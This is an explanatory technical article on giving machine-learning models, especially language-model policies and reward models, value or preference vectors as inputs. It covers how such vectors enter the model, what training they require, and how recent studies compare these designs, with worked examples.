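# Value vectors as input features in machine-learning models: effects on behaviour and interpretability

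## What is a value vector, and what does it mean to give one to a model?

A value vector is a list of numbers that represent how much each of several values should count in a decision. The values usually have names, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, security or fairness, and each has its own position in the list. Engineers can give a machine-learning model this list along with the ordinary data. If the model has been trained to use such lists, changing the numbers can change its behaviour without retraining.

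In the older approach, an engineer fixes the trade-off before training by combining everything that matters into a single score, trains a model to maximise it, then looks at the result and adjusts the score. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to this. In one of their examples, storing more water in a reservoir for irrigation raises the risk of floods for people on the shore. Whoever sets the score in effect decides between the farmers and the people on the shore, and Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not make that decision. A model with one trade-off built in also needs more training when people change their minds. Training one model that takes the trade-off as an input can also take less GPU time than training several models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*,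 trained such a language model in 8.95 hours of GPU time, about a tenth of what it took to train a separate model for each trade-off.

### From f(x) to f(x, v)

A learned model is a function, f(x), that turns input data x into an output. Training adjusts the function's internal parameters until its outputs on known examples are good enough. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a "feature" as an input variable and a "feature vector" as the array of feature values for one example. Its example is a model that predicts students' test scores from the weather, using temperature, humidity and pressure as features. One feature vector might be 15, 47, 998.

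Conditioning a model on a value vector v means giving it v as an extra input, so that f(x) becomes f(x, v). To a person, x describes the case and v states what should count in dealing with it, but mathematically both are numbers on which the output may depend. A function that returns the same output for every v is still a function of x and v, so conditioning a model on v does not guarantee that its output will change with v, or change in the right direction.

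A model has to convert text into numbers, usually in the form of an embedding, which Google's *Embeddings* defines as a vector representation of data in an "embedding space", generally one with fewer dimensions than the raw data. A value vector can therefore reach a language model as numbers or as words. Lee and colleagues write it at the front of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model embeds those words like any others.

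A policy is a model that chooses actions by assigning a probability to each possible action in a given state. A language model is a policy if we treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. When the model is also given preference weights w, the probability of reply y to prompt x is usually written π(y | x, w).

A reward model scores outputs, and a policy learns from those scores. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which engineers first fit the reward model to pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other, and then adjust the policy so that its replies earn high scores. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the standard formula for the first step. The probability that people prefer reply y₁ to reply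 y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. A reward model can also take a value vector as input, so that its scores depend on whose priorities the vector represents.

### Two replies and a switch

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Reply A explains every method, including one that could set fire to the roof. Reply B explains only the safe methods and leaves out a lot that the user wanted to know. Two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, score each reply from 0 to 1. Reply A gets (0.9, 0.2) and reply B gets (0.5, 0.8).

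Linear scalarisation turns each pair into one number by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. With weights (0.8, 0.2), reply A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reply A | Reply B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.56 | A |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.62 | tie |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.74 | B |

Reply A scores 0.4 higher than reply B on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on harmlessness, so the two tie when 0.4w = 0.6(1 − w), which gives a helpfulness weight w of 0.6. A wins above that weight and B wins below it. Moving the weight from 0.95 to 0.65 therefore doesn't change the choice, but moving it from 0.61 to 0.59 reverses it.

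Hayes and colleagues define a weight as how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total, so a weight means little without the units. If the harmlessness scores ran from 0 to 10 instead, with 2 for A and 8 for B, the switch would come at about 0.94, and weights of (0.8, 0.2) would favour B. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) therefore brings each objective's scores to a common scale before weighting them.

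Neither A nor B is better than the other on both values. A reply C with scores (0.4, 0.7) would be worse than B on both, so nobody who cares about these two values has a reason to choose it. B "dominates" C, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, here A and B. Moving along it improves one objective at the expense of another.

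The arithmetic above is a way to choose between two finished replies. A policy conditioned on weights writes a single reply without explicitly making that comparison. If training has gone well, a prompt with weights (0.8, 0.2) tends to produce something like A, and the same prompt with weights (0.2, 0.8) tends to produce something like B. The weighted sum is used in the training signal, but the trained policy doesn't have to compute it.

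### Four kinds of vector

The pairs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) are preference weights, which give the relative importance of the objectives. The entries are non-negative and sum to one, so raising one means lowering another. Some authors drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated household agent a "persona" of seven non-negative weights, for values such as achievement, stimulation and security of the environment, and multiplies these by the gains that each action brings. Doubling all seven weights would not change the ranking of any two courses of action, because the weights affect the ranking only through their proportions.

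Target levels look like importance weights but mean something different. "Harmlessness 4 out of 5" specifies how harmless the reply should be, whatever happens to the other values. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used strings such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", on a scale from 0 to 9. Its main evaluation set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0, which makes sense as a specification but not as a division of importance. A target may be impossible for any reply to meet, and in the wasp example a target of (0.9, 0.8) fits neither reply. Another drawback, which Lee and colleagues point out, is that whoever sets a target has to know the range of the scores beforehand.

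Preference weights and targets lead to different choices between A and a reply D with scores (0.95, 0.85). D beats A on both scores, so it wins under any preference weights. But if (0.8, 0.2) is a target to be matched exactly, A is much closer, because D is far too harmless. Some systems mix the two kinds of vector. He et al. define theirs as preference weights, but part of their training objective penalises the squared distance between the average reward scores and the vector, which treats the same numbers as target scores.

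Scores from a questionnaire on human values describe a person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people rate how similar they are to 57 described persons on a scale from 1 to 6. Each item belongs to one of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each value and subtracted that person's overall mean, so a negative score marks a value that the person ranks below their own average. These scores don't specify what a reply should contain, so the system first works out which values matter for the question. A language model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, the system multiplies that rating by the person's score, and the two values with the highest products guide the reply. For example, if a person scores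 0.8 for achievement and 1.2 for security, and the model rates their relevance to a question as 1 and 0.5, the products are 0.8 for achievement and 0.6 for security.

The entries of a learned user vector have no labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced a reward model that infers a vector z from a user's past choices between pairs of outputs, then scores new outputs with z as an extra input, r(x, y, z). Training determines what each number does. In a simple test about preferences between pets, Kim and Kim found that when the method worked, reversing all of a user's choices roughly reversed the sign of the inferred vector. When it failed, the vector hardly changed and the scores did not depend on it. The reversal shows that the vector carries information about the user, but not what any individual entry means.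 A user can set preference weights or target levels by hand, and can at least inspect a questionnaire profile, but can change a learned vector only by making different choices.

### Where values can enter a system

Supplying values as an input is only one way to bring them into a system. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three methods on the same profiles. First, they described the selected values in the prompt. Second, they trained a small set of additional parameters for each value, using pairs of replies in which only one reply expressed the value. Third, they added a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it generated text. They also combined the last two methods with the prompt.

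When values enter only through the training objective, the finished model has no list of values that a user can change. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of rubric scores as the reward and varies one weight while holding the rest fixed. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the trained model more helpful and also more harmful. These weights look just like preference weights, but they act only during training, so a user who wants a different balance needs a different model.

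During training, a value vector can be part of both the input and the reward. Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt and use the same weights to add up the rewards, so that the policy learns which behaviour goes with which weights. After training, the weights are used only in the prompt.

Karouzos and Aletras present a harder case to classify. Their method, LambdaMix, keeps the original language model frozen and adds one small correction to its parameters for each objective. The entries of the preference vector λ set the strength of each correction:

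W(λ) = W₀ + (α/r) · (λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …)

Here W₀ is a frozen parameter matrix, each product BₜAₜ is the correction for one objective, and α/r is a constant. No number from λ appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues might not count this as conditioning, since they distinguish conditioning on a stated preference from interventions on activations or weights. But LambdaMix still fits the form f(x, v), because the user supplies λ alongside the prompt and the corrections were trained under many different values of λ. A steering vector, by contrast, acts on a model that may never have had such an input in training. LambdaMix therefore counts as using a value vector as an input, unlike plain activation steering.

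### Two other meanings of "value"

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the "value function" gives the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards, meaning the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses this standard definition, which has nothing to do with helpfulness or fairness. With several objectives there is one expected return for each, and Hayes and colleagues call that list a "value vector". Their formula for linear scalarisation multiplies it by a "weight vector". In the wasp example, (0.9, 0.2) would be the closest thing to a value vector in their vocabulary, and the priorities (0.8, 0.2) would be the weight vector.

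The other meaning comes from the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention mechanism computes weighted sums of vectors that engineers call "values". Every transformer computes these vectors as intermediate results, whether or not anyone has stated a priority.

### From goals to preferences

The idea of using a model's input to tell it what to pursue goes back at least to *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). That paper extended the value function from V(s), where s is a state, to V(s, g), where g is a goal, and found that it could generalise to goals not seen in training. Abels and colleagues replaced the goal with a list of weights. In their test problem, Minecart, an agent digs up two kinds of ore, sells them and burns fuel on the way, and the weights follow the changing prices. The possible weights fall into seven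 regions, each with its own best policy, compared with two in the wasp example. Dong and colleagues brought the approach to general-purpose chat in 2023, with target levels for seven attributes. By 2025, π(y | x, w) was a standard way to state the problem for language models, as in *Preference Orchestrator* (2025). The systems of 2026 differ mostly in how they take in w and which weights they train on. He and colleagues put w before the prompt with special markers, Lee and colleagues write it as an English sentence, and Karouzos and Aletras leave the prompt unchanged and use w to set the mixture of corrections.

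## How does the vector enter the model, and when can it change a decision?

The simplest way to give a model a value vector is concatenation, which means appending v to the ordinary input x. If x has 300 numbers and v has two, the model receives 302. The first layer of a neural network multiplies this list by a matrix W of learned parameters. Some columns of W only ever multiply numbers from x, and the others only ever multiply numbers from v, so the product splits into two parts:

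W[x; v] = Wₓx + Wᵥv

The article *Feature-wise transformations* makes this split and concludes that concatenation is equivalent to "conditional biasing". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its result. Wᵥv depends on v but not on x, so in the first layer the vector only shifts the bias.

If the model has no other layers, the vector can't change which of the two replies about the wasps' nest wins. Suppose a linear reward model adds a reply's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, then adds twice the vector's helpfulness weight and subtracts its harmlessness weight. Before the weights are included, reply A, with scores (0.9, 0.2), totals 1.1, and reply B, with (0.5, 0.8), totals 1.3. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) add 1.4 to both, giving 2.5 and 2.7. Weights of (0.2, 0.8) subtract 0.4 from both, giving 0.7 and 0.9. B leads by 0.2 each time, and would do so with any other coefficients on the weights,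 because the vector adds the same amount to both replies.

Training on pairs of replies can't fix this, because the standard formula for the probability that people prefer one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the vector's contribution cancels out of that difference. The coefficients on v therefore don't affect the training error, so the data can't determine their values. Linear scalarisation avoids the problem because it multiplies each weight by a score specific to the reply, as in 0.8 × 0.9.

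### A linear classifier with a movable threshold

A linear classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Each class has its own coefficients for v, so the vector can shift the scores by different amounts and change the decision. For a given v, the shift in each class's score is the same whatever the other inputs are.

Suppose a classifier decides whether a chatbot answers a question or refuses. "Answer" leads "refuse" by 3 points for a question about baking bread and by 0.5 for the question about the wasps' nest, and it trails by 2 for a request for help making nerve gas. If a higher harmlessness weight lowers one of these leads by 1 point, it lowers all three by 1 point. The leads become 2, −0.5 and −3, so the chatbot now refuses the question about the wasps' nest, and the other two decisions stay the same. The vector has moved the threshold for answering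 without changing how the three questions rank by lead.

A movable threshold is sometimes enough, but it fails when one value calls for opposite decisions in different situations. For example, if a system controls the lock on a building's door, people who care about safety want the door locked when a stranger is trying the handle at night, but open when the building is on fire. A linear classifier that favours "lock" when the safety weight goes up will also favour it during the fire.

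A model can handle the door example correctly only if the effect of v depends on x. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. A model that ranks replies needs an interaction between v and the reply, which engineers can create in several ways.

### Hidden layers

One hidden layer with a non-linear function is enough for the wasps. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Consider this scorer with two hidden units:

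score = ReLU(helpfulness + its weight − 1) + ReLU(harmlessness + its weight − 1)

With weights (0.8, 0.2), reply A gets 0.7 + 0 and reply B gets 0.3 + 0, so A wins. With weights (0.2, 0.8), A gets 0.1 + 0 and B gets 0 + 0.6, so B wins. The vector still enters each unit as a shift in the bias, but the shift affects some replies more than others because ReLU outputs zero whenever the unit's total stays below zero.

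A network with hidden layers that receives x and v concatenated can represent an interaction between them, but it has to learn that interaction during training. The other designs build the interaction in by multiplying something computed from x by something computed from v.

### Two streams and a dot product

The universal value function approximators of Schaul and colleagues estimate the value of a state s for a goal g. The two-stream version of their network turns s and g into separate embeddings and takes their dot product, V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g), by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

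The embeddings were trained from observed values, arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The table was factored into one short vector per row and one per column, and networks were then trained to predict the row vectors from the states and the column vectors from the goals. A new goal gets its own vector, which can be combined with the vector for any state.

In linear scalarisation, the simplest case of this design, φ gives a reply's scores, ψ returns the weights unchanged, and the dot product is the weighted sum of the scores. Learned embeddings can have more entries than there are values, but having too few limits how a change of goal can reorder the states. If each embedding had only one entry, changing the goal could only keep the ranking of the states, reverse it or make them all tie.

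### Scaling features

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, works inside the network. An intermediate layer produces a list of features F₁, F₂ and so on. A small network reads v and produces two numbers for each feature, a scale γ and a shift β, and the layer passes on

γᵢ(v) × Fᵢ + βᵢ(v)

Using only the shift would have the same effect as concatenation. The scale creates the interaction, because the effect of changing it depends on the feature's size and sign. A scale of zero switches a feature off, and a negative scale reverses it. In the door example, one feature might be positive for a stranger and negative for a fire. A larger scale then pushes the decision towards "lock" for the stranger and "unlock" for the fire.

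*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to a language model's parameters. A second network turns a user's choices between pairs of replies into a list of factors τ. The language model then runs with parameters θ ⊙ τ, where ⊙ means that each entry of θ is multiplied by the matching entry of τ.

### Generating or adapting the weights of the network

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) tests a small hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the parameters of another network. The main network computes features from the state alone, while the hypernetwork takes only the preference weights as input and computes the matrix for the last layer. Multiplying this matrix by the features combines the state and preference information.

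Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, ruled out generating a whole large language model for each vector, because it would have billions of parameters. They also considered generating only low-rank adapters, which are small learned corrections like the ones in LambdaMix. But the adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model still had nearly 20 million parameters, which they judged too many to generate reliably.

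Panacea instead learns one set of adapters and writes the preference weights into them. Each matrix of the model becomes

W(λ) = W₀ + Σᵢ σᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ + s Σⱼ λⱼ cⱼdⱼᵀ

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix. The first sum is a correction that doesn't depend on the user's weights, and it has eight terms in the experiments. The second sum has one term for each value, multiplied by the user's weight λⱼ and a learned scale s. When the layer receives an input h, value j contributes s × λⱼ × (dⱼ · h) × cⱼ. Because dⱼ · h depends on the input, the same λ has different effects on different prompts. Unlike LambdaMix, Panacea has the shared correction and a separate learned scale for each matrix.

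The scale was essential. The strengths σᵢ of the shared terms were commonly between 0.01 and 0.00001, while preference weights run up to 1, so unscaled weights could dominate. Zhong and colleagues tried fixed scales from 1 down to 0.00001, and all gave much worse trade-offs than the learned scales. The position of the adapters mattered less. Adapting only the attention layers, only the other layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting everything, but adapting only the last ten worked worse.

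In a test of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, while Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per value and averages their parameters, reached 517. Hypervolume measures the size of the region that a model's outcomes dominate, so larger is better. The gap can't be attributed only to where the vector enters the model, because Panacea also trains on mixed weightings of the values and Rewarded Soups doesn't.

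Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers the whole Pareto front, assuming that the adapted model can reach the best possible weighted score for every λ. A sceptic would doubt much of that assumption, so the experiments are better evidence that a few numbers in each adapter are enough.

### Words and special tokens

A prompt also creates interactions between v and x. In a transformer, each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and dot products determine how much it takes from each one. If an earlier position holds "80% harmless" and the current one holds part of the user's question, the dot product multiplies numbers computed from v by numbers computed from x. This happens in every layer, so the architecture doesn't restrict the vector to a simple linear effect.

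Engineers can label the weights with ordinary words, as Lee and colleagues do, or with special tokens added to the vocabulary, similar to the markers that He and colleagues put around the weights. The model has already learned associations for ordinary words, so it may treat "harmless" roughly as intended. A new token has no such associations, so the model has to learn a useful embedding for it during fine-tuning. Either way, the model still has to learn that a weight of 0.8 calls for more of a value than 0.6, and how much more.

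### Comparing entry points in language models

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, compared four entry points for the vector. They trained models from the T5 family, mostly with 220 million parameters, to summarise articles. Three scores measured factual consistency, overlap with a reference summary and general quality. The factuality score favoured concise summaries and the other two favoured longer ones, so choosing the weights involved a trade-off.

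Three versions of the model kept a separate copy of some or all of its parameters for each score and averaged the copies using the scores' weights. One version copied the whole model, one only the attention layers and one only the final layer. A fourth version had the weights in its prompt. All four trained on many different sets of weights for the same number of steps.

Conditioning the whole model or just the attention layers gave a wide, even spread of trade-offs, while conditioning the final layer or the prompt mostly gave outcomes that bunched together. The whole-model and attention versions responded well to the weights after 10,000 training steps, but the prompt version needed about 60,000. Conditioning only the attention layers worked nearly as well as conditioning the whole model and used about a fifth as much extra memory.

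Wang and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare summaries of 2,000 articles under weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Whole-model conditioning beat the prompt version by 11.6 percentage points, and attention conditioning beat it by 16.5.

These results are a weak guide to prompting today. With 60 million parameters, the prompt version produced nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it was given, but with 770 million its trade-offs were much better spread out. Current models are far larger, and the trend suggests that the disadvantage of prompting shrinks with size. The paper is better evidence that a vector in a small model's prompt can have little effect on its output.

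It also gives an example of why late mixing can fail, in which three replies have scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). A policy trained only on the first score always gives the first reply, and a policy trained only on the second always gives the second. With equal weights, the third reply is best, scoring 0.75 while the others score 0.5. But neither policy gives it, so no mixture of their output probabilities will produce it. Joint training on many weights can avoid this, because it rewards the model for giving the compromise reply.

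In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a single number as input. This number, α, is a risk level that sets what share of the model's worst replies training should improve. At α = 0.1, the training objective is the average score of the worst tenth. They trained a model with 70 million parameters at five levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, and tested it at four levels in between.

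Conditioning the attention layers or the final layer on α again worked better than writing α in the prompt, but this time the attention version was only slightly better than the final-layer one. The attention version needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a policy with a fixed risk level. It kept five sets of adjustable parameters, which a small network mixed according to α. Using one set instead of five lowered the average score on the safety task by 7.6%, while using sixteen raised it by only 0.4%.

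However, the main safety test provides little evidence about whether the model used α. At the four new levels, the conditioned policy scored 8.54, 8.71, 9.08 and 9.19. A policy trained only for α = 0.1, with no risk input, scored 8.48, 8.68, 9.06 and 9.14. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs. A model could do well on this test by being cautious at every level, so the test can't distinguish an entry point that works from one the model ignores. A better test is to vary α while holding the measure fixed. When Liu and colleagues did that, the worst replies changed smoothly and mostly in the right direction.

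### Architectures for agents

In reinforcement learning, the best design seems to depend on the task. Terekhov and Gulcehre compared their hypernetwork with two other designs. The "multi-body" network processes the state once for each objective and averages the resulting features using the preference weights. The "merge" network, which is close to FiLM without the shift, computes one list of numbers from the state and another from the preference weights, each between 0 and 1, and multiplies them entry by entry.

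They had first tried averaging the outputs for each objective at the end of the network, just before it picks an action. That was not expressive enough, so they moved the averaging back to the features, where more layers follow.

The table gives the hypervolume for Minecart, the ore-digging problem from Abels and colleagues, and for Reacher, where controlling a two-jointed arm involves trade-offs among four targets. The figures are averages over five runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

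| Design | Minecart | Minecart without randomness | Reacher (tens of millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-body | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 136.2 ± 10.1 | 2.64 ± 0.87 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 93.8 ± 6.0 | 2.45 ± 0.91 |
| Merge | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 50.4 ± 42.1 | 3.33 ± 0.17 |

The merge network came last on both versions of Minecart and first on Reacher. Its lead on Reacher is small compared with the spread between runs, but its deficit on Minecart isn't. All three designs multiply something from the state by something from the weights, so including this multiplication doesn't determine how well a network will learn to use it.

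### The same input with different training signals

In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave every policy the preference weights as an input and varied the stage of training at which they combined the objectives into one number. Simulated humanoids learned to walk, and the weights set the relative importance of five features of their style: low energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness.

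Reward-level aggregation adds up the weighted rewards at the start. Advantage-level aggregation uses a separate network for each objective, called a critic, to predict future reward. It then adds up the weighted advantages, where an advantage is the amount by which an action did better than the critic predicted. Loss-level aggregation combines the objectives only after each advantage has gone through the formula that limits the size of an update. The reward and advantage levels would be equivalent with perfect critics, because advantages add up just as rewards do, so any differences between them must come from errors in the critics or details of the software.

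To measure the response, Huang and colleagues raised one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 15 steps and computed the average slope of that style's reward, which is on a scale from 0 to 1. A slope of 0.45 means the reward rose by about 0.41 over the whole range. They also measured the average slope for the other four styles, ignoring its sign. They ran these tests in two simulation frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, with three training runs for each method.

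| Framework and aggregation | Slope for the chosen style | Average slope for the others |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 |
| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the objectives early roughly doubled the response, but it also changed the other styles more. Huang and colleagues suggest that combining objectives early gives a wide range of behaviour but reduces precision. The wide range looks specific to ProtoMotions. The early method also scored far higher there on the basic walking task, at 0.76 against about 0.4 for the other methods, so the others may simply have learned less. In MimicKit, all three methods did about equally well at walking and had similar responses, and the later methods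 had the larger hypervolume.

Some of what Huang and colleagues count as leakage in the slopes for the other styles is the policy following its weights. The weights sum to one, so raising the weight on arm swing from 0.05 to 0.95 cuts the combined weight on everything else from 0.95 to 0.05. A policy that followed its weights perfectly would often let the other styles get worse.

A policy can receive a style weight as input and barely respond to it. Under advantage-level aggregation in ProtoMotions, the slope for smoothness was 0.009, and a higher smoothness weight went with smoother walking in 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reward-level aggregation, with the same architecture and input, gave a slope of 0.165 and smoother walking in 89% of comparisons. But the reward-level policy also did badly in a driving simulator with nine objectives, where raising a weight changed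 each of the other objectives, on average, nearly eight times as much as the intended one.

### Ethical theories as extra features in a classifier

In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbers about ethics help a classifier that already has the text. They assembled 450 descriptions of ethical dilemmas, 30 for each of 15 ethical theories, such as act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and the ethics of care. The classifier had to name the theory that fitted each dilemma.

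DeepSeek V3, a language model, assigned each case three numbers that sum to one, for consequentialism (judging acts by their outcomes), virtue ethics (judging by character) and deontology (judging by duties). The numbers describe the case, not anyone's preferences, although they look like preference weights. Aijaz and colleagues computed further features from them, such as the gap between the top two theories. The classifier also received 1,920 numbers from three text-embedding models, and labels such as the severity of the consequences and the intention behind the act.

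A combination of four learners takes these features as input. One is a linear support vector machine, which can use the theory scores only to shift each class by a fixed amount. The other three build decision trees, which can split the cases by deontology score and then use different features on each side, creating an interaction.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text, context labels and theory scores | 88.9% |
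| Text and context labels | 85.6% |
| Text and theory scores | 81.1% |
| Text only | 77.8% |

The theory scores added 3.3 percentage points with or without the context labels, and the context labels added 7.8 points with or without the theory scores. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that both kinds of feature contribute something beyond the language of the case.

The evidence that the theory scores improve accuracy is thin. The paper doesn't report the size of the test set, but every accuracy it gives is a multiple of 1/90, so there were probably 90 test cases, a fifth of the data. On that assumption, the full classifier got 80 right and the one without theory scores got 77. The 95% confidence interval for 80 out of 90 is about 81% to 94%, and 77 out of 90 falls well within it. Even if the theory scores corrected three cases and introduced no errors, a result that one-sided would occur by chance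 about a quarter of the time. The context labels made a difference of seven cases, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The theory scores also aren't independent of the text, since a language model produced them by reading the cases. DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases, because Aijaz and colleagues couldn't find 30 real ones for every theory. Dilemmas that a model wrote to illustrate a particular theory may well be easier for a model to score, so the accuracy gain could be smaller on cases from other sources. An accuracy gain wouldn't show that changing the three scores changes the classification of a given case. Testing that would require changing the scores while holding the text and labels fixed, then rerunning the trained classifier.

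## What must training do for the model to use the vector?

A model whose architecture lets v and x interact can still give the same output for every v. Training changes the parameters only to reduce errors or raise rewards on the training examples, so the model learns to use v only if that helps. With some common ways of preparing the data, using v doesn't help.

### When ignoring the vector costs nothing

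If the vector never changes during training, the training data don't determine how the model will respond to a new one. Suppose every training example has a helpfulness weight of 0.5, and one unit of the network computes b + cw, where w is the weight and b and c are learned. If the unit's output should be 1 in every example, then b = 1 and c = 0 fit perfectly, but so do b = 0 and c = 2. At w = 0.8, the first pair still gives 1 and the second gives 1.6. Training could produce either pair, depending on accidents such as the network's random starting values.

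Varying the vector during training doesn't teach the model to use it if the right answers stay the same. Suppose engineers take an ordinary set of questions x and answers y, and attach random preference weights v to each question. For a model that minimises squared error, the best output is the average answer given the inputs, E[y | x, v]. If v carries no information about y once x is known, this equals E[y | x], so the best output doesn't depend on v.

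If the best answer rarely depends on v, the training signal for using v is weak. In the wasp example, reply B beats reply C at every weight, so a model can learn about the weights only by comparing A and B. Lee and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. The summaries were nearly identical at every weight, and even training a separate model for each weight produced little variety. The two reward models agreed on which of two summaries was better 43.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores. When scores are unrelated, some summaries will do well on both, and those are good choices at almost any weight. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time, so improving one usually meant giving up some of the other.

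Even when the trade-off is real, using the vector may improve the score only a little. Lee and colleagues prove that a policy that ignores its weights does best by acting as if they were always at their average. If the helpfulness weight in the wasp example is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its average is 0.5, and the best single reply is B, with an average weighted score of 0.65. A policy that writes A when the weight is above 0.6 and B when it is below averages 0.73, so using the weights raises the average score by 0.08. If the weights in training never went above 0.6, using them would not raise the score at all, because B would always be the best reply.

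A model may also fit the training data with a proxy for the vector. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on logs in which children's accounts always have a harmlessness weight of 0.9 and adults' accounts always have 0.3. Children's messages differ in spelling and subject, so a model can predict the weight from the message without using the vector. An adult who writes like a child would then get the answer a child would get, whatever the weight was set to. Testing on more data from the same logs wouldn't reveal this, because the proxy works there too. Choosing v independently of x removes the proxy, because the same kind of question then appears with many different vectors.

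For the model to use the vector, training must include vectors that vary independently of the question, and a target or reward that changes with the vector. Engineers mainly do this in two ways. They can measure existing outputs and write the scores into the input, or they can choose weights first and reward outputs that suit those weights.

### Writing measured scores into the input

SteerLM, the chat system from Dong and colleagues, takes the first approach. Its training data consist of prompts x and replies y, and each reply has a list of scores r for attributes such as helpfulness. Engineers put the scores in the input and train the model to predict the reply by maximising log P(y | x, r). Since r describes y, it contains information about the reply that the prompt lacks. If the data include both replies about the wasps' nest, only the scores indicate which one comes next, so the model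 makes fewer errors if it uses them. After training, users enter the scores they want.

This approach doesn't fully prevent proxies, because the scores come with the data instead of being drawn independently. If nearly all the replies to dangerous questions had low helpfulness scores, the question alone would predict most of the score.

If no reply can meet a target, the model has seen no example of it, so its output is unpredictable. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a target of 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity in a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*.

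Rewards-in-Context, another method from 2024, also writes target scores into the prompt. It begins with supervised training on scored replies, then repeatedly has the model write new replies, keeps the good ones and trains on those. If users state preference weights, a separate function has to convert these into target scores. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, which learns from comparisons between new replies. They used both methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Rewards-in-Context offered a wide range of trade-offs after one pass through the data but hardly improved after that. Their own method started with a narrow range and higher rewards, and the range grew with further training. They tentatively suggest that this is because supervised training doesn't generalise much beyond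 the examples.

Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, avoids impossible targets by having the user state a direction instead of a level. Whatever the direction, one of the available replies has the highest score. The vector has length 1 and its entries can be negative, so a user who wants helpful but short replies might choose 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. On a scale from 0 to 100, a reply with a helpfulness of 80 and a verbosity of 60 then scores 0.8 × 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 28. A reply with 70 and 40 scores 32, so it is preferred.

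For each prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled five directions and had the model write 16 replies for each. They kept the reply with the highest total, put the direction in the system prompt and trained the model to produce that reply. They did this for four rounds. The training is ordinary supervised training, except that the target reply also depends on the direction, which they chose independently of the prompt.

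The method needs a model whose replies already vary, since otherwise there is little to select from. The starting model had not been trained on directions, so for the first round Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model on half of the data and used it to generate 80 replies per prompt with different target scores. The directions they sampled ran from pure helpfulness to an equal balance of helpfulness and brevity. They saw no need to reward verbosity because helpful replies tend to be long anyway, so the model was never trained on requests for longer replies.

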